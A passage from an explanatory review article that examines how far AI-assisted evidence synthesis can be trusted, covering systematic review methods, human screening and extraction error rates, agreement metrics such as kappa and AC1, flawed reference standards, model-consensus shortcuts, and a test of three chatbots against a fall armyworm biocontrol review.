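# Can AI-assisted evidence synthesis be trusted in the life sciences? Model outputs compared with curated databases and expert-verified reviews

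## How evidence reviews and curated databases are made, and what AI tools do in them

Evidence synthesis means gathering the studies on a question and working out what they show together. Doctors, conservation managers and agricultural advisers rely on it because single studies often disagree and few people have time to read them all. Its most formal product is the systematic review, which follows a written protocol to find, select, appraise and combine all studies on a question. Specialists also build curated databases of facts that they have taken from the literature and checked. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, researchers have given parts of this work, and sometimes all of it, to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a request. To see how far they can rely on the results, researchers compare them with human-made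 reviews and databases. How much they can conclude from the comparison depends on how the people who made those reviews and databases worked and how often they made mistakes.

### One question, step by step

The fall armyworm (*Spodoptera frugiperda*) is a moth native to the Americas whose caterpillars eat maize, rice and sorghum. Scientists first detected it in West Africa in 2016, and it has since reached more than 80 countries. Farmers mostly fight it with insecticides, although many insects, fungi and viruses kill it. *Global scientific progress and shortfalls in biological control of the fall armyworm* (Wyckhuys, Akutse and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the world literature to establish which of these natural enemies kill it, and how well. Wyckhuys, Akutse and colleagues later used that review as the reference standard for scoring three chatbots in *Human versus machine*.

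*Leveraging AI to improve evidence synthesis in conservation* (Berger-Tal, Wong and colleagues, 2024) divides a systematic review into eight steps, from the question to the report. Reviewers usually frame the question by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). For the fall armyworm, a PICO question might ask whether spraying a fungus (intervention) on infested maize (population) kills more larvae (outcome) than leaving the crop unsprayed (comparator). Wyckhuys and colleagues ask a much broader question, which is what insects and fungi kill the fall armyworm. They count 46 known pathogens, 304 parasitoids (insects whose young grow in or on a host and kill it) and 215 predators, so their question breaks up into hundreds of PICO questions and their review is partly an inventory.

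Next the team writes a protocol, which fixes the search and the rules for including studies before anyone has seen the results. If the team registers it publicly, they cannot quietly change the rules to suit what they find. Wyckhuys and colleagues describe no registered protocol in their methods section, which is not unusual even in medicine. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues repeated ten published health reviews in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026), and only five had registered or shared a protocol.

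The armyworm team searched Web of Science, a subscription index of journals, on 3 March 2023. They ran separate searches for pathogens, parasitoids and predators, each combining the names of the pest with words such as "biocontrol" or "management" and words for the type of enemy. The searches returned 710, 320 and 215 publications, and the team added others from the reference lists. Medical reviews typically search more than one index, and those that Hamilton and colleagues repeated used a median of five.

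Reviewers then screen the studies, deciding first from the abstract and then from the full text whether each one belongs. Wyckhuys and colleagues kept a paper only if it reported how well an enemy performed in the laboratory or how common it was on maize plants in the field. They dropped field data from other crops, and surveys that caught predators with soil baits or pitfall traps. For pathogens, this left 127 laboratory studies and 35 field studies. According to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Cochrane, the international network whose reviews set the standard in medicine, prefers two independent screeners for abstracts but accepts one, and requires two for the final decision on the full text. Wyckhuys and colleagues do not mention a second screener.

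Data extraction means copying defined items from each study into a table. The armyworm table included the species, the country, the life stage of the pest and the share of larvae killed. When a laboratory study tested several strains or doses, the team recorded only the best value. They also converted predator counts to numbers per plant by assuming seven maize plants per square metre. Anyone scoring a model against the table needs to know these rules, because a chatbot that read all the same papers and averaged their results would still get different numbers.

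Reviewers then appraise each study, checking whether its design could have distorted its result, for instance because the researchers did not allocate plots or patients at random. Wyckhuys and colleagues criticise the literature as a whole instead of grading individual studies. For example, they note that 94% of the field studies on pathogens gave no data on how armyworm numbers changed over the season.

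In the synthesis step, reviewers combine the results of the remaining studies. A meta-analysis pools them into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies. The armyworm review reports simpler averages. The fungus *Metarhizium rileyi* infected an average of 24% of larvae across nine studies in the Americas, with a maximum of 92% in Brazil. Across five studies in the regions that the pest has invaded, the average was 32%.

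Last comes a statement of certainty. Reviewers in medicine generally use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates each finding separately, at one of four levels:

- High: reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.
- Moderate: the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it may differ substantially.
- Low: confidence is limited, and the true effect may well differ substantially.
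- Very low: the true effect probably differs substantially from the estimate.

Under GRADE, findings from randomised trials start with a rating of high and those from observational studies start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for flawed methods, conflicting results between studies, evidence that only indirectly addresses the question, sparse data, or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it, most often because an effect is very large. The armyworm review doesn't include these ratings, so readers have to judge each average by the number of studies printed beside it. Sprays of the fungus *Beauveria bassiana* killed an average of 78% of larvae in the invaded regions, but that figure comes from two studies, and a GRADE panel would probably lower its rating for sparse data alone.

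### Curated databases

A review answers its question as of one date, and somebody has to redo it when new studies appear. Curators add to a database continually, one record at a time. Conservation Evidence, a University of Cambridge project on what happens to wildlife when people take a given action, such as putting up nest boxes, sits between the two. *Building a tool to overcome barriers in research-implementation spaces* (Sutherland, Taylor and colleagues) describes how its staff work. They mostly read the title and abstract of every item in chosen journals and report series, from the first issue on, instead of using search terms, so that they also catch actions nobody had thought to search for. They measure how well they agree with one another and correct the inconsistencies. They go through the broad journals every year, and the specialist ones when a subject such as bats or peatland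 comes up for synthesis.

For each subject, an advisory board averaging about twelve experts comments on a protocol. Conservation Evidence's *Synopsis protocols* lists each protocol with its public registration. The synopsis authors then write a standard paragraph on each study and file it under the action that the study tested. A separate panel scores the collected evidence for each action from 0 to 100% on effectiveness, certainty and harm. Conservation Evidence's *What Works in Conservation* describes the scoring procedure, a version of the Delphi method in which panel members score anonymously, see a summary of everyone's scores and comments, and may then revise their own scores. The median scores determine the action's category. An action is classed as "beneficial" if effectiveness and certainty both exceed 60% and harm is below 20%. If certainty is below 40%, the action is classed as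 "unknown effectiveness", however high its effectiveness score. The certainty scores are medians of expert judgement and do not translate into GRADE levels.

PomBase, a knowledgebase on fission yeast biology, holds much smaller units of fact. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues explain how such resources grow in *Empowering biological knowledgebases*. Automated queries bring in new papers from PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature. Curators pick out those with usable findings, read them in full and enter each finding as a structured record. One PomBase record links the yeast gene *hta1*, which codes for a histone (a protein that packages DNA), to a standard term for its function, with a code for the type of experiment and the identifier of the paper. The curator who reads the paper makes the judgement, and users can check it using the code and identifier.

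Only about 100 to 200 people worldwide do this work full time. They aim for error rates near zero because mistakes spread. Biologists have used some 1.2 million hand-made records of gene function to infer more than a billion others. Curators at UniProtKB, a large protein knowledgebase, do not try to find every paper within its scope, and its staff consider at most 2 to 3% of the papers in PubMed suitable for manual curation. So if a model reports a fact that the database lacks, the fact may be made up, or it may come from a paper that no curator has read yet.

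### How often human reviewers err

Writing about AI tools for reviews often repeats the claims that a single screener misses 13% of the relevant studies and that around 15% of extracted items contain errors. The screening figure comes from one randomised trial, but the extraction figure is harder to trace.

Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, recruited 280 people through Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers help to sort studies. After a training exercise, the participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. One screener found 86.6% of the relevant studies (confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2%), and two found 97.5%. However, pairs correctly rejected only 68.7% of the irrelevant abstracts, compared with 79.2% for one person. Other crowd results are similar.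 For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review, Cochrane Crowd volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%).

Professional reviewers also make errors. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) examined the records of 25 reviews from an American evidence centre and found that 10.8% of individual decisions on abstracts conflicted with the final list of studies. Most of these conflicts were probably harmless, because they include every abstract that a reviewer cautiously kept and the team dropped after reading the full text. The figure does not count studies that both reviewers wrongly excluded. The share of studies missed also varies widely between reviewers and topics. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* collected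 23 cases of one person screening alone. The same group's later paper, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, gives the median share of studies missed in these cases as 5%, with a range from 0 to 58%.

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) gives the 15% figure for data extraction errors and links it to *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017). But Mathes and colleagues calculated no such average. They found six studies with widely different results. One found error rates of 8 to 42%, depending on the outcome and the review. In another, reviewers made errors in about a quarter of the items, whether they had long experience or almost none. About 14 to 16% of the items had wrong values, and the other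 errors were omissions, which may be where the 15% figure comes from.

*A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) measured the error rates of 26 pairs of people, with each pair extracting data from six articles using three procedures in turn. The error rate was 16% when one person extracted the data and the other verified it, and 17% when they did the same with software that linked each item to its place in the article. It was 15% when both worked independently and then settled their differences. A model that errs on 15% of items therefore roughly matches a pair of people using the most careful procedure, provided that the items are equally hard and researchers count errors in the same way.

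Some errors come from disagreement over definitions rather than recording mistakes. For *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, trained evaluators recorded in duplicate whether medical articles shared their data, and a later audit corrected about a third of the labels it examined in that category. The evaluators' disagreements were mostly about what counts as sharing.

These errors change estimates more often than they change conclusions. Hamilton and colleagues had specialists repeat the searches and calculations of their ten reviews without seeing the original results. In about half the searches, the number of records differed from the original by more than 10%, and eight of the ten meta-analyses differed by more than 10% in the estimate or its confidence interval. After the team corrected its own mistakes and settled the remaining discrepancies, five meta-analyses still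 differed by that much. Only one of the blinded repeats reversed the direction or statistical significance of a result, and none did after the corrections. Missed studies can affect conclusions more. One of the evaluations of single screening found that conclusions changed substantially in three of six cases.

### Four kinds of tool

Reviewers used software before they used language models. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who make reviews, health assessments and guidelines, in which 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Many had also stopped using one, mainly because they did not know how well it performed. Older screening programs mostly rank abstracts by likely relevance, and people decide which ones to keep. Language models can make that decision themselves, and how they reach it depends on what the user supplies.

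| Kind of tool | What it is given | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering from memory | The question alone | Framing the question, drafting the protocol, or directly at the conclusion |
| Web-grounded chatbot | The question and access to a search engine | At the search; it returns a conclusion in the same reply |
| Pipeline | The documents, with inclusion criteria or a list of fields to fill | Screening, data extraction and sometimes appraisal |
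| Agent | A goal and a set of tools | Any step, in an order that it chooses |

Early versions of ChatGPT answered from patterns in their training data, without retrieving any documents. Users therefore had no source to check an answer against, and an invented species or reference could look the same as a real one. The three systems in *Human versus machine* (ChatGPT-5, the same model with an academic search add-on called ScholarAI, and DeepSeek-R1) could search the web. The researchers asked them, for example, for the average and maximum field parasitism rates of the 25 best-performing parasitoids, without specifying which kinds of publication to use. General chatbots like these may be unable to read paywalled papers, and users see only what the chatbot reports about the papers it found and rejected.

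In a pipeline the user fixes the steps. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* examined ISLaR, a commercial-style review platform. ISLaR extracted the same fields as four human reviewers, gave the passage of text behind each value where there was one, and left a field blank where the study had no value. Small changes to a pipeline's input can greatly change its results. Berger-Tal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, screening criteria and 11,270 titles and abstracts on artificial light and bird movement. It picked out 66 of the 215 relevant papers. When they added 46 examples of papers to include and 46 of papers to exclude, it picked out 200 of them.

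An agent plans its own work, searches, reads what it finds, then revises the plan and searches again. "Deep research" products do this over many rounds before they answer. Wood and colleagues expect agents to help curators apply their rules more consistently, with a person checking the output. One model can serve in all four roles, so a result for "ChatGPT" is hard to interpret without knowing which documents, search tools and instructions it had.

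## How agreement with a human reference is scored

A tool's score against a human reference depends on the formula researchers use, what they count as a match, and how often the reference is wrong. The same set of decisions can score 95% under one formula and 16% under another.

### One screening tool, eight scores

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible for the review, and a screening tool has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 95%. The tool finds 95 of the eligible studies (true positives, TP) and misses 5 (false negatives, FN). Of the 9,900 ineligible records, it correctly rejects 9,405 (true negatives, TN) and wrongly passes 495 (false positives, FP). The table compares its scores with those of a tool that rejects every record.

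| Score | Formula | Screening tool | Tool that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% | 100% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | TP / (TP + FP) | 16% | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all records | 95% | 99% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 28% | 0% |
| Jaccard overlap | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 16% | 0% |
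| Cohen's kappa | (A − C) / (1 − C) | 0.26 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (A − C) / (1 − C), with a different C | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reviewers usually care most about recall, because nobody looks again at a study that the screener rejected. But recall doesn't count false alarms, so a tool that passes all 10,000 records has a recall of 100%. Specificity does count them, but it leaves out missed studies. A specificity of 95% can also sound stricter than it is, because the tool still passes 5% of the ineligible records. Here that is 495 records, about five times the number of eligible studies.

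Precision shows this directly, because only 95 of the 590 records that the tool passes belong in the review. It doesn't count missed studies, so a tool that passed only one record, an eligible one, and missed the other 99 eligible records would have a precision of 100%. Precision also depends on the share of records that are eligible. If 1,000 of the 10,000 records were eligible, the same tool would have a precision of 68%, so readers can't compare precision between two reviews without knowing that share for each. A low precision can still be good by human standards. On these 10,000 records, a single volunteer screener as accurate as those in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues would pass about 2,060 ineligible ones, for a precision of 4%.

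Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless for screening. Most records are ineligible, so rejecting every record can be 99% accurate. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between missing eligible records and including ineligible ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) illustrates this problem with two invented medical tests on 572 patients. Both agree with the comparison method on 96.5% of patients, but one misses 19 of 59 positives and the other misses 1 of 41.

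F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. It does not count true negatives, so rejecting irrelevant records earns no credit. But it gives a missed study and a false alarm the same weight. A tool with a recall of 16% and a precision of 95% would have the same F1 as the one in the table, even though it would miss 84% of the relevant studies, too many for a review. Jaccard overlap is the number of records that both sides include divided by the number that either includes. It equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it is never higher than F1 and always ranks tools in the same order.

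Kappa and AC1 are agreement coefficients that correct for chance. Both equal (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the share of records on which tool and reference agree, here 0.95, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. For kappa, C is tr + (1 − t)(1 − r), where t is the share of records the tool includes (0.059) and r is the share the reference includes (0.01). C is then 0.932, because two raters who both reject nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or 0.26. For AC1, C is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of t and r (0.0345). C is then only 0.067, so AC1 is 0.95.

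*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the labels that most papers attach to kappa, from "slight" for values up to 0.20 to "almost perfect" above 0.80. By those labels, the tool's agreement with the reference is "fair" under kappa and "almost perfect" under AC1 for the same decisions. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1, because values of the two coefficients are not comparable. Papers still use them for AC1. For example, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76 for one pair of clinicians diagnosing the same patients, and graded them "moderate" and "substantial".

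AC1 exists because kappa can fall close to zero when nearly all items belong to one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three people classify 57 trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. The three agreed on 84%, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. Zec and colleagues concluded that AC1 might always be the right choice. But the low kappa reflected a real disagreement. One evaluator put no trials in the "community" category while the others put four and six there, so there was no community trial on which all three agreed.

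AC1 can be badly misleading for screening, where the rare category is the one that matters. A tool that rejects everything has an AC1 of 0.99, higher than that of the tool that finds 95 of 100 eligible studies. Kappa is 0 for the first tool, but its drawback is that it changes with the share of eligible records. With 1,000 eligible records instead of 100, the second tool's kappa would be 0.76. AC1 is more informative for extraction fields where most studies share the same value and a mistake on a common value matters as much as one on a rare value. Neither coefficient shows whether the tool or the reference is right, since swapping them leaves both coefficients unchanged.

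### Lists and the values in them

When a researcher asks a chatbot for the best parasitoids of the fall armyworm and their parasitism rates, the names and the rates need separate scores. Coverage is scored on the names. If the reference and the chatbot each list 25 species and share 10, recall and precision are both 40% and Jaccard overlap is 25% (10 shared names out of 40 distinct ones). Specificity, accuracy and kappa don't apply, because they require a count of the species that both lists correctly leave out, and nobody can count those.

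Recall depends heavily on which reference list the researcher chooses. Against the armyworm review's full inventory of 304 parasitoids, a chatbot that names 25 can reach a recall of at most 8%, even if every name is right. Precision can be misleading because a species missing from the reference was not necessarily invented, and only a literature search can show whether it was. Both measures also work on written conclusions if the researcher first splits them into single facts.

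The accuracy of values can be measured only for species that appear on both lists. A chatbot that names three of the 25 species and gives the correct rate for each has perfect accuracy but only 12% coverage. The shared species are probably the best studied, with the figures that are easiest to find, so accuracy on them is likely to overstate accuracy on the rest.

Researchers often express an error in a value as a percentage deviation, which is the reported value minus the true one, divided by the true one. This measure makes an overestimate look larger than an underestimate by the same factor. If the true parasitism rate is 2% and the chatbot reports 26%, the deviation is +1,200%. If the true rate is 26% and the chatbot reports 2%, the deviation is −92%. Both answers are wrong by a factor of 13, but the mean of the two deviations is +554%, which wrongly suggests that the chatbot tends to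 overestimate. An underestimate can't go below −100%, while an overestimate has no upper limit, so a few overestimates of small numbers can dominate an average.

The logarithm of the ratio of reported to true value avoids this. With natural logarithms, the errors become +2.56 and −2.56, and their mean is zero, which correctly shows no overall tendency to report too high or too low. To measure the size of the errors, the researcher averages them without their signs and converts back, which gives the factor of 13. The log ratio is undefined when either value is zero, which happens when a field survey finds no parasitism. Adding a small constant solves this, but the choice of constant affects the result, so it is safer to report the zeros separately. The ratio can also hide large differences near 100%. If a fungus truly kills 90% of larvae and the chatbot reports 98%, the ratio is only 1.09,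 although the share of survivors has fallen from 10% to 2%. Comparing odds (the share killed divided by the share surviving) instead of percentages handles both ends of the scale.

### Deciding whether two answers match

Every score so far depends on someone deciding which answers are correct. This is trivial for a yes-or-no screening decision, but for a species name, an outcome or a sentence about the evidence, deciding what counts as correct can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

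The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the two answers character by character, sometimes after standardising numbers and abbreviations. The fungus *Metarhizium rileyi* was formerly *Nomuraea rileyi*, so if the reference uses the current name, a model that gives the old one would be marked wrong twice, for a missing species and for an apparently invented one. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using the answers of four models that had each extracted 22 items from 91 articles on AI in brain imaging. By exact match, the models were right on 46.5 to 56.4% of items. Three reviewers then marked the answers again under written rules, which accepted differences in abbreviation, capitalisation, synonyms and minor wording if the meaning stayed the same. The scores rose to between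 80.5 and 83.4%, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from about ten points to less than three. An earlier study of the same answers had scored all four models at 0% on one field, each article's main performance measure, although the models had found the right measure in about 90% of the articles.

Expert rating avoids most of these mistakes but relies on the rater's judgement. *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026) compared four systems on documents about AI and work. Two experts, who did not know which system had written each answer, graded extracted fields as exact, partial or absent and rated longer answers against set criteria, in some cases from one to five. The total score depends on how much credit the researchers choose to give a "partial" grade. Experts can also interpret the question differently. For example, a rater who doesn't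 know that the armyworm table holds only the best value from each laboratory study may mark a chatbot's average as right or wrong. Some raters are also harsher than others. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) cites an evaluation programme in which two people scoring the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

Another language model, often called a judge, scores answers much faster than experts do. Gumus uses a judge to grade agents that answer treatment questions from recent Cochrane reviews. The judge receives one criterion at a time, such as whether the answer gives the right direction of effect, and returns "met" or "not met" with a one-sentence reason. A second judge from a different model family gave the same result on 94% of about 8,000 such decisions. In earlier work that Gumus cites, judge models agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with one another.

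The remaining disagreement was concentrated in one criterion, which deducts points for citing an irrelevant source. In a set of 169 answers, the second judge applied this penalty to 43% and the first judge to 1%. As a result, three pairs of agents differed enough to rank under the second judge, and none did under the first. Judges can also be too literal. For evidence of moderate certainty, the criteria asked for wording such as "probably" or "likely", and the judge did not accept "appears to". In a trial run with empty answers, the judge marked 14 of 30 as refusals to answer, and Gumus had to reword the criterion. As of November 2026, no physician had checked the judges' decisions in this benchmark, so the 94% measures only their consistency with each other, and their accuracy is unknown.

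Most criteria in this benchmark are met most of the time, and kappa tends to be low in that situation even when raters agree. Gumus therefore reports two other measures alongside kappa: AC1 and macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts. The screening tool in the example has an F1 of 28% for eligible records and 97% for ineligible ones, so its macro-F1 is 62%, compared with 50% for the tool that rejects everything.

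### When the reference is wrong

If a reference is right on 90% of yes-or-no items, a perfect model will disagree with it on the other 10% and score 90%. A model that is right 98% of the time will score about 88% if its errors are independent of the reference's, because both are right on 88.2% of the items (0.98 × 0.90) and both are wrong, and therefore agree, on 0.2% (0.02 × 0.10). The model's apparent error rate of about 12% is about six times its real rate of 2%.

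*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the general formula. Let θ be the model's true accuracy, s the chance that the human reference marks a correct answer as correct, and a the chance that it marks a wrong answer as correct. The measured score is then

sθ + a(1 − θ)

and a researcher who knows s and a can work backwards to the true accuracy:

θ = (score − a) / (s − a).

With s at 0.9 and a at 0.1, a score of 88.4% corrects to the true accuracy of 98%. But the correction is very sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the reference. Assuming the reference is right 92% of the time instead of 90%, the same score implies a true accuracy of 95.7%. Assuming 88%, it implies slightly more than 100%, which is impossible. Errors in the reference also make models look closer in accuracy than they are. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 82%, about six points below the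 98% model, although the real gap is eight points.

People make enough errors in data extraction that even a perfect model would score only about 85% against tables made by the most careful pairs in the 2019 trial of extraction methods.

In screening, the effect of errors in the reference depends on which records they affect. Suppose the reference for the 10,000 records includes all 100 eligible studies but also mistakenly includes 1% of the ineligible ones, or 99 records. The reference is still right on 99% of its decisions, but a perfect tool would reject those 99 records and have a measured recall of 100 out of 199, or 50%. If the reference instead omits eligible studies, any tool that finds them will have a lower measured precision.

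So far we have assumed that the model's errors are independent of the reference's. If the two tend to make the same errors, the score comes out too high instead, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out for medical imaging. For example, if the reference is right on 90% of items, a model that gives the same answers, errors included, scores 100%, while a perfect model scores 90%. Shared errors could happen when an ambiguous sentence in an article misleads both the human and the model, or when the model has seen the published table in its training data. The researcher then cannot tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. When a company compares its test with a method that is not a true reference standard, the FDA recommends the terms "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" in place of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can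 agree and both be wrong.

### Adjudication and its cost

The usual way to find out who is right is adjudication, in which further experts go back to the study and decide. This takes a lot of work. Sanlier and colleagues started from a dataset that three reviewers had already agreed on. Two people then recoded all 2,002 items from the original articles, and a third settled their differences. This added more than 4,000 judgements for 91 articles. Shafqat and colleagues had two experts independently label 244 documents for screening. The experts agreed on 92.2% (kappa 0.80) and discussed the remaining documents, about 19, until they reached a consensus.

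Researchers can save most of this effort by adjudicating only the items on which the model and the reference disagree. In the screening example, that means checking 500 records instead of 10,000. But correcting only those items can inflate the score. The FDA, which calls the practice discrepant resolution, gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. An expert checks the nine disagreements and sides with the new test in eight. If researchers correct the older test's results for those eight patients, agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. The true state of every patient is known in this example, however, and the new test is right on only 212 of them, or 96.4%. Both tests were wrong on seven patients, whom the expert did not check because the tests agreed.

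Checking only disagreements can never lower a score, because an item can move from disagreement to agreement but not the other way. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the score. In the example, a coin toss would decide four or five of the nine cases in favour of the new test and raise agreement to about 98%. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect reference, also describes the practice as biased and typically not recommended. The check shows whether the model or the reference is right more often in the disputed cases, and it's a sensible way to repair a dataset, but it can't produce a valid recall or precision.

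The remedy is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreements as well and scale up the errors found there. This works well for extraction, where errors are fairly common, but less well for screening. Suppose experts recheck 500 of the 9,405 records that both the tool and the reference rejected, and find no eligible study. The upper confidence limit for the share missed is then about 3 in 500, or 0.6%, which would be about 56 missed studies. That is a lot compared with the 100 the reviewers know about. To rule out even a few shared misses, the experts would have to recheck most of those records.

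Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, found errors in a human reference for two evidence-synthesis tasks. Two reviewers had independently read 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology trials and recorded whether the treatment was a drug and how many patients were randomised, with a third reviewer settling disagreements. The team then ran eight small open models on the same tasks. Whenever at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer rechecked the abstract. This reviewer sided with the models in 38 of 88 rechecked abstracts for the drug task and 18 of 45 for the patient-number task. From these corrections, the team calculated that the original human reference had been 96.3% accurate for the drug task and 98.3% accurate for the patient-number task.

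The reviewer rejected the models' answer more often than not, so they weren't simply deferring to the models. But they could read the models' explanations, which may have made the answers more persuasive. In the drug task, nobody rechecked the other 932 abstracts, and the two percentages assume that the human answers there were all correct. The corrected dataset then became the reference for scoring the same models, which the FDA advises against because it biases the result in favour of the test being evaluated. In the drug task, 37 of the 38 corrections changed the answer from drug to non-drug. Careless slips would probably go both ways, so this looks more like a difference over what counts as a drug.

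### Models as a substitute for the reference

Courvoisier and colleagues also proposed that when several models give the same answer, researchers can accept it without a human check and send only the remaining items to people. They tested every combination of three to seven of the eight models. Requiring more models to agree raised accuracy but reduced the number of abstracts that got an answer. In the drug task, when two out of three models had to agree, 99.8% of abstracts got an answer and 92.9% of those answers were right. When all three had to agree, 98.2% of the answers were right, but only 76.1% of abstracts got one.

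Requiring four out of five models to agree was a good compromise. It gave an answer for 86.6% of abstracts in the drug task and 89.9% in the patient-number task, with accuracies of 97.8% and 99.2%. A single human reviewer was right 89.4% and 94.6% of the time. Weak models did little harm because they mostly prevented agreement and rarely led to agreement on a wrong answer. The models were small ones from 2024, and each needed only a few seconds per abstract on a consumer computer.

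The comparison with the human reference isn't quite fair. The 97.8% applies only to the abstracts on which the models agreed, which are probably the easier ones, while the human figure of 96.3% covers all of them. The difference is also small enough that bias in the reference could account for some of it. Courvoisier and colleagues attribute the method's success to models trained on different data making different mistakes, so that a wrong answer rarely wins enough votes. That makes sense for patient numbers, where many wrong answers are possible, but the drug task has only one wrong answer, so any models that err on the same abstract will agree.

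The key question is therefore how often models err together, and the evidence from other tasks is not encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So better models will make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors will probably be common to several models.

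Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned this into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average correlation φ between their errors, their votes are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people per item. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The task is more subjective than counting patients, and the correlation may well be lower for plain facts.

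The same correlation would matter a great deal in screening. If two models each missed 5 of 100 eligible studies and their errors were independent, they would jointly miss 0.25 studies on average. With a correlation of 0.39, they would jointly miss about two, roughly eight times as many, and no disagreement between the models would alert reviewers to those studies.

Shared errors cause a further problem when one model serves as the answer key for others. Kim and colleagues scored models this way and found that the key inflated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which got no credit for correctly answering questions that the key had wrong. Models from the same company as the key tended to gain the most. A judge given the human answer should be less prone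 to this, since it only has to compare two texts.

When models agree with each other but not with the reference, the question or the reference may be flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four models answered wrongly. Possible explanations include misconceptions the models share and faults in the questions, but the study had too few items to tell these apart.

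Data extraction shows the same pattern, with large differences between fields. In the study by Sanlier and colleagues, all four models gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items. Of these answers, 14.2% did not match the expert reference exactly, and 4.7% were still wrong once the reviewers accepted equivalent wording. Unanimous answers matched exactly 96.6% of the time for the simplest fields, 73.2% for fields of medium complexity, and 38.1% for the most complex fields, which called for judgements about a study's methods. The last figure is based on only 21 items. The models also agreed with one another more than they agreed with the experts, partly because the experts had used a different set of labels for one field.

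Sanlier and colleagues then estimated how much work agreement between models could save. They counted a full manual check as one unit of effort and a quick verification as 0.2. If people accept unanimous answers unread, quickly verify those on which three models agree, and check everything else in full, the effort falls by about 59%. The weight of 0.2 is an assumption, but at 0.5 the saving would still be about 54%. However, 4.7% of the unanimous answers are wrong, and nobody would check them.

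## Chatbots asked for a complete review: tests in crop protection and medicine

The simplest way to test a chatbot against human reviewers is to ask it for the contents of a finished review and compare its answer with theirs. A farm adviser or a doctor with no training in reviews would probably use a chatbot this way too. But the researchers see only the final answer, so when a number is wrong, they usually can't tell whether the chatbot missed a paper, misread it or made the number up.

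### Three chatbots and the fall armyworm

Between 15 August and 5 September 2025, Wyckhuys and colleagues put standard prompts to ChatGPT-5, ScholarAI and DeepSeek-R1 and compared the answers with their own 2024 review. They used five sets of prompts, which asked for:

- the average and maximum prevalence of ten pathogens in the field, and the share of larvae they kill;
- the average peak parasitism rates of selected egg and larval parasitoids in the laboratory;
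- the average and maximum field parasitism rates of the 25 best-performing parasitoids;
- the average peak number of prey that 10 predators of eggs and 39 predators of larvae eat over a lifetime in the laboratory;
- the average and maximum densities of the 25 most abundant predators on maize plants.

They asked the field questions separately for the Americas and for the regions the moth has invaded. In the prompts for parasitoids and predators in the field, they told the chatbots to leave out experiments in which researchers had released natural enemies. They set no limits on the language of the publications.

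Many of the values in the answers were far from those in the review. The table shows the lowest and highest deviations across all three chatbots. It also gives them as factors, because percentage deviations are lopsided.

| Measure | Lowest and highest deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
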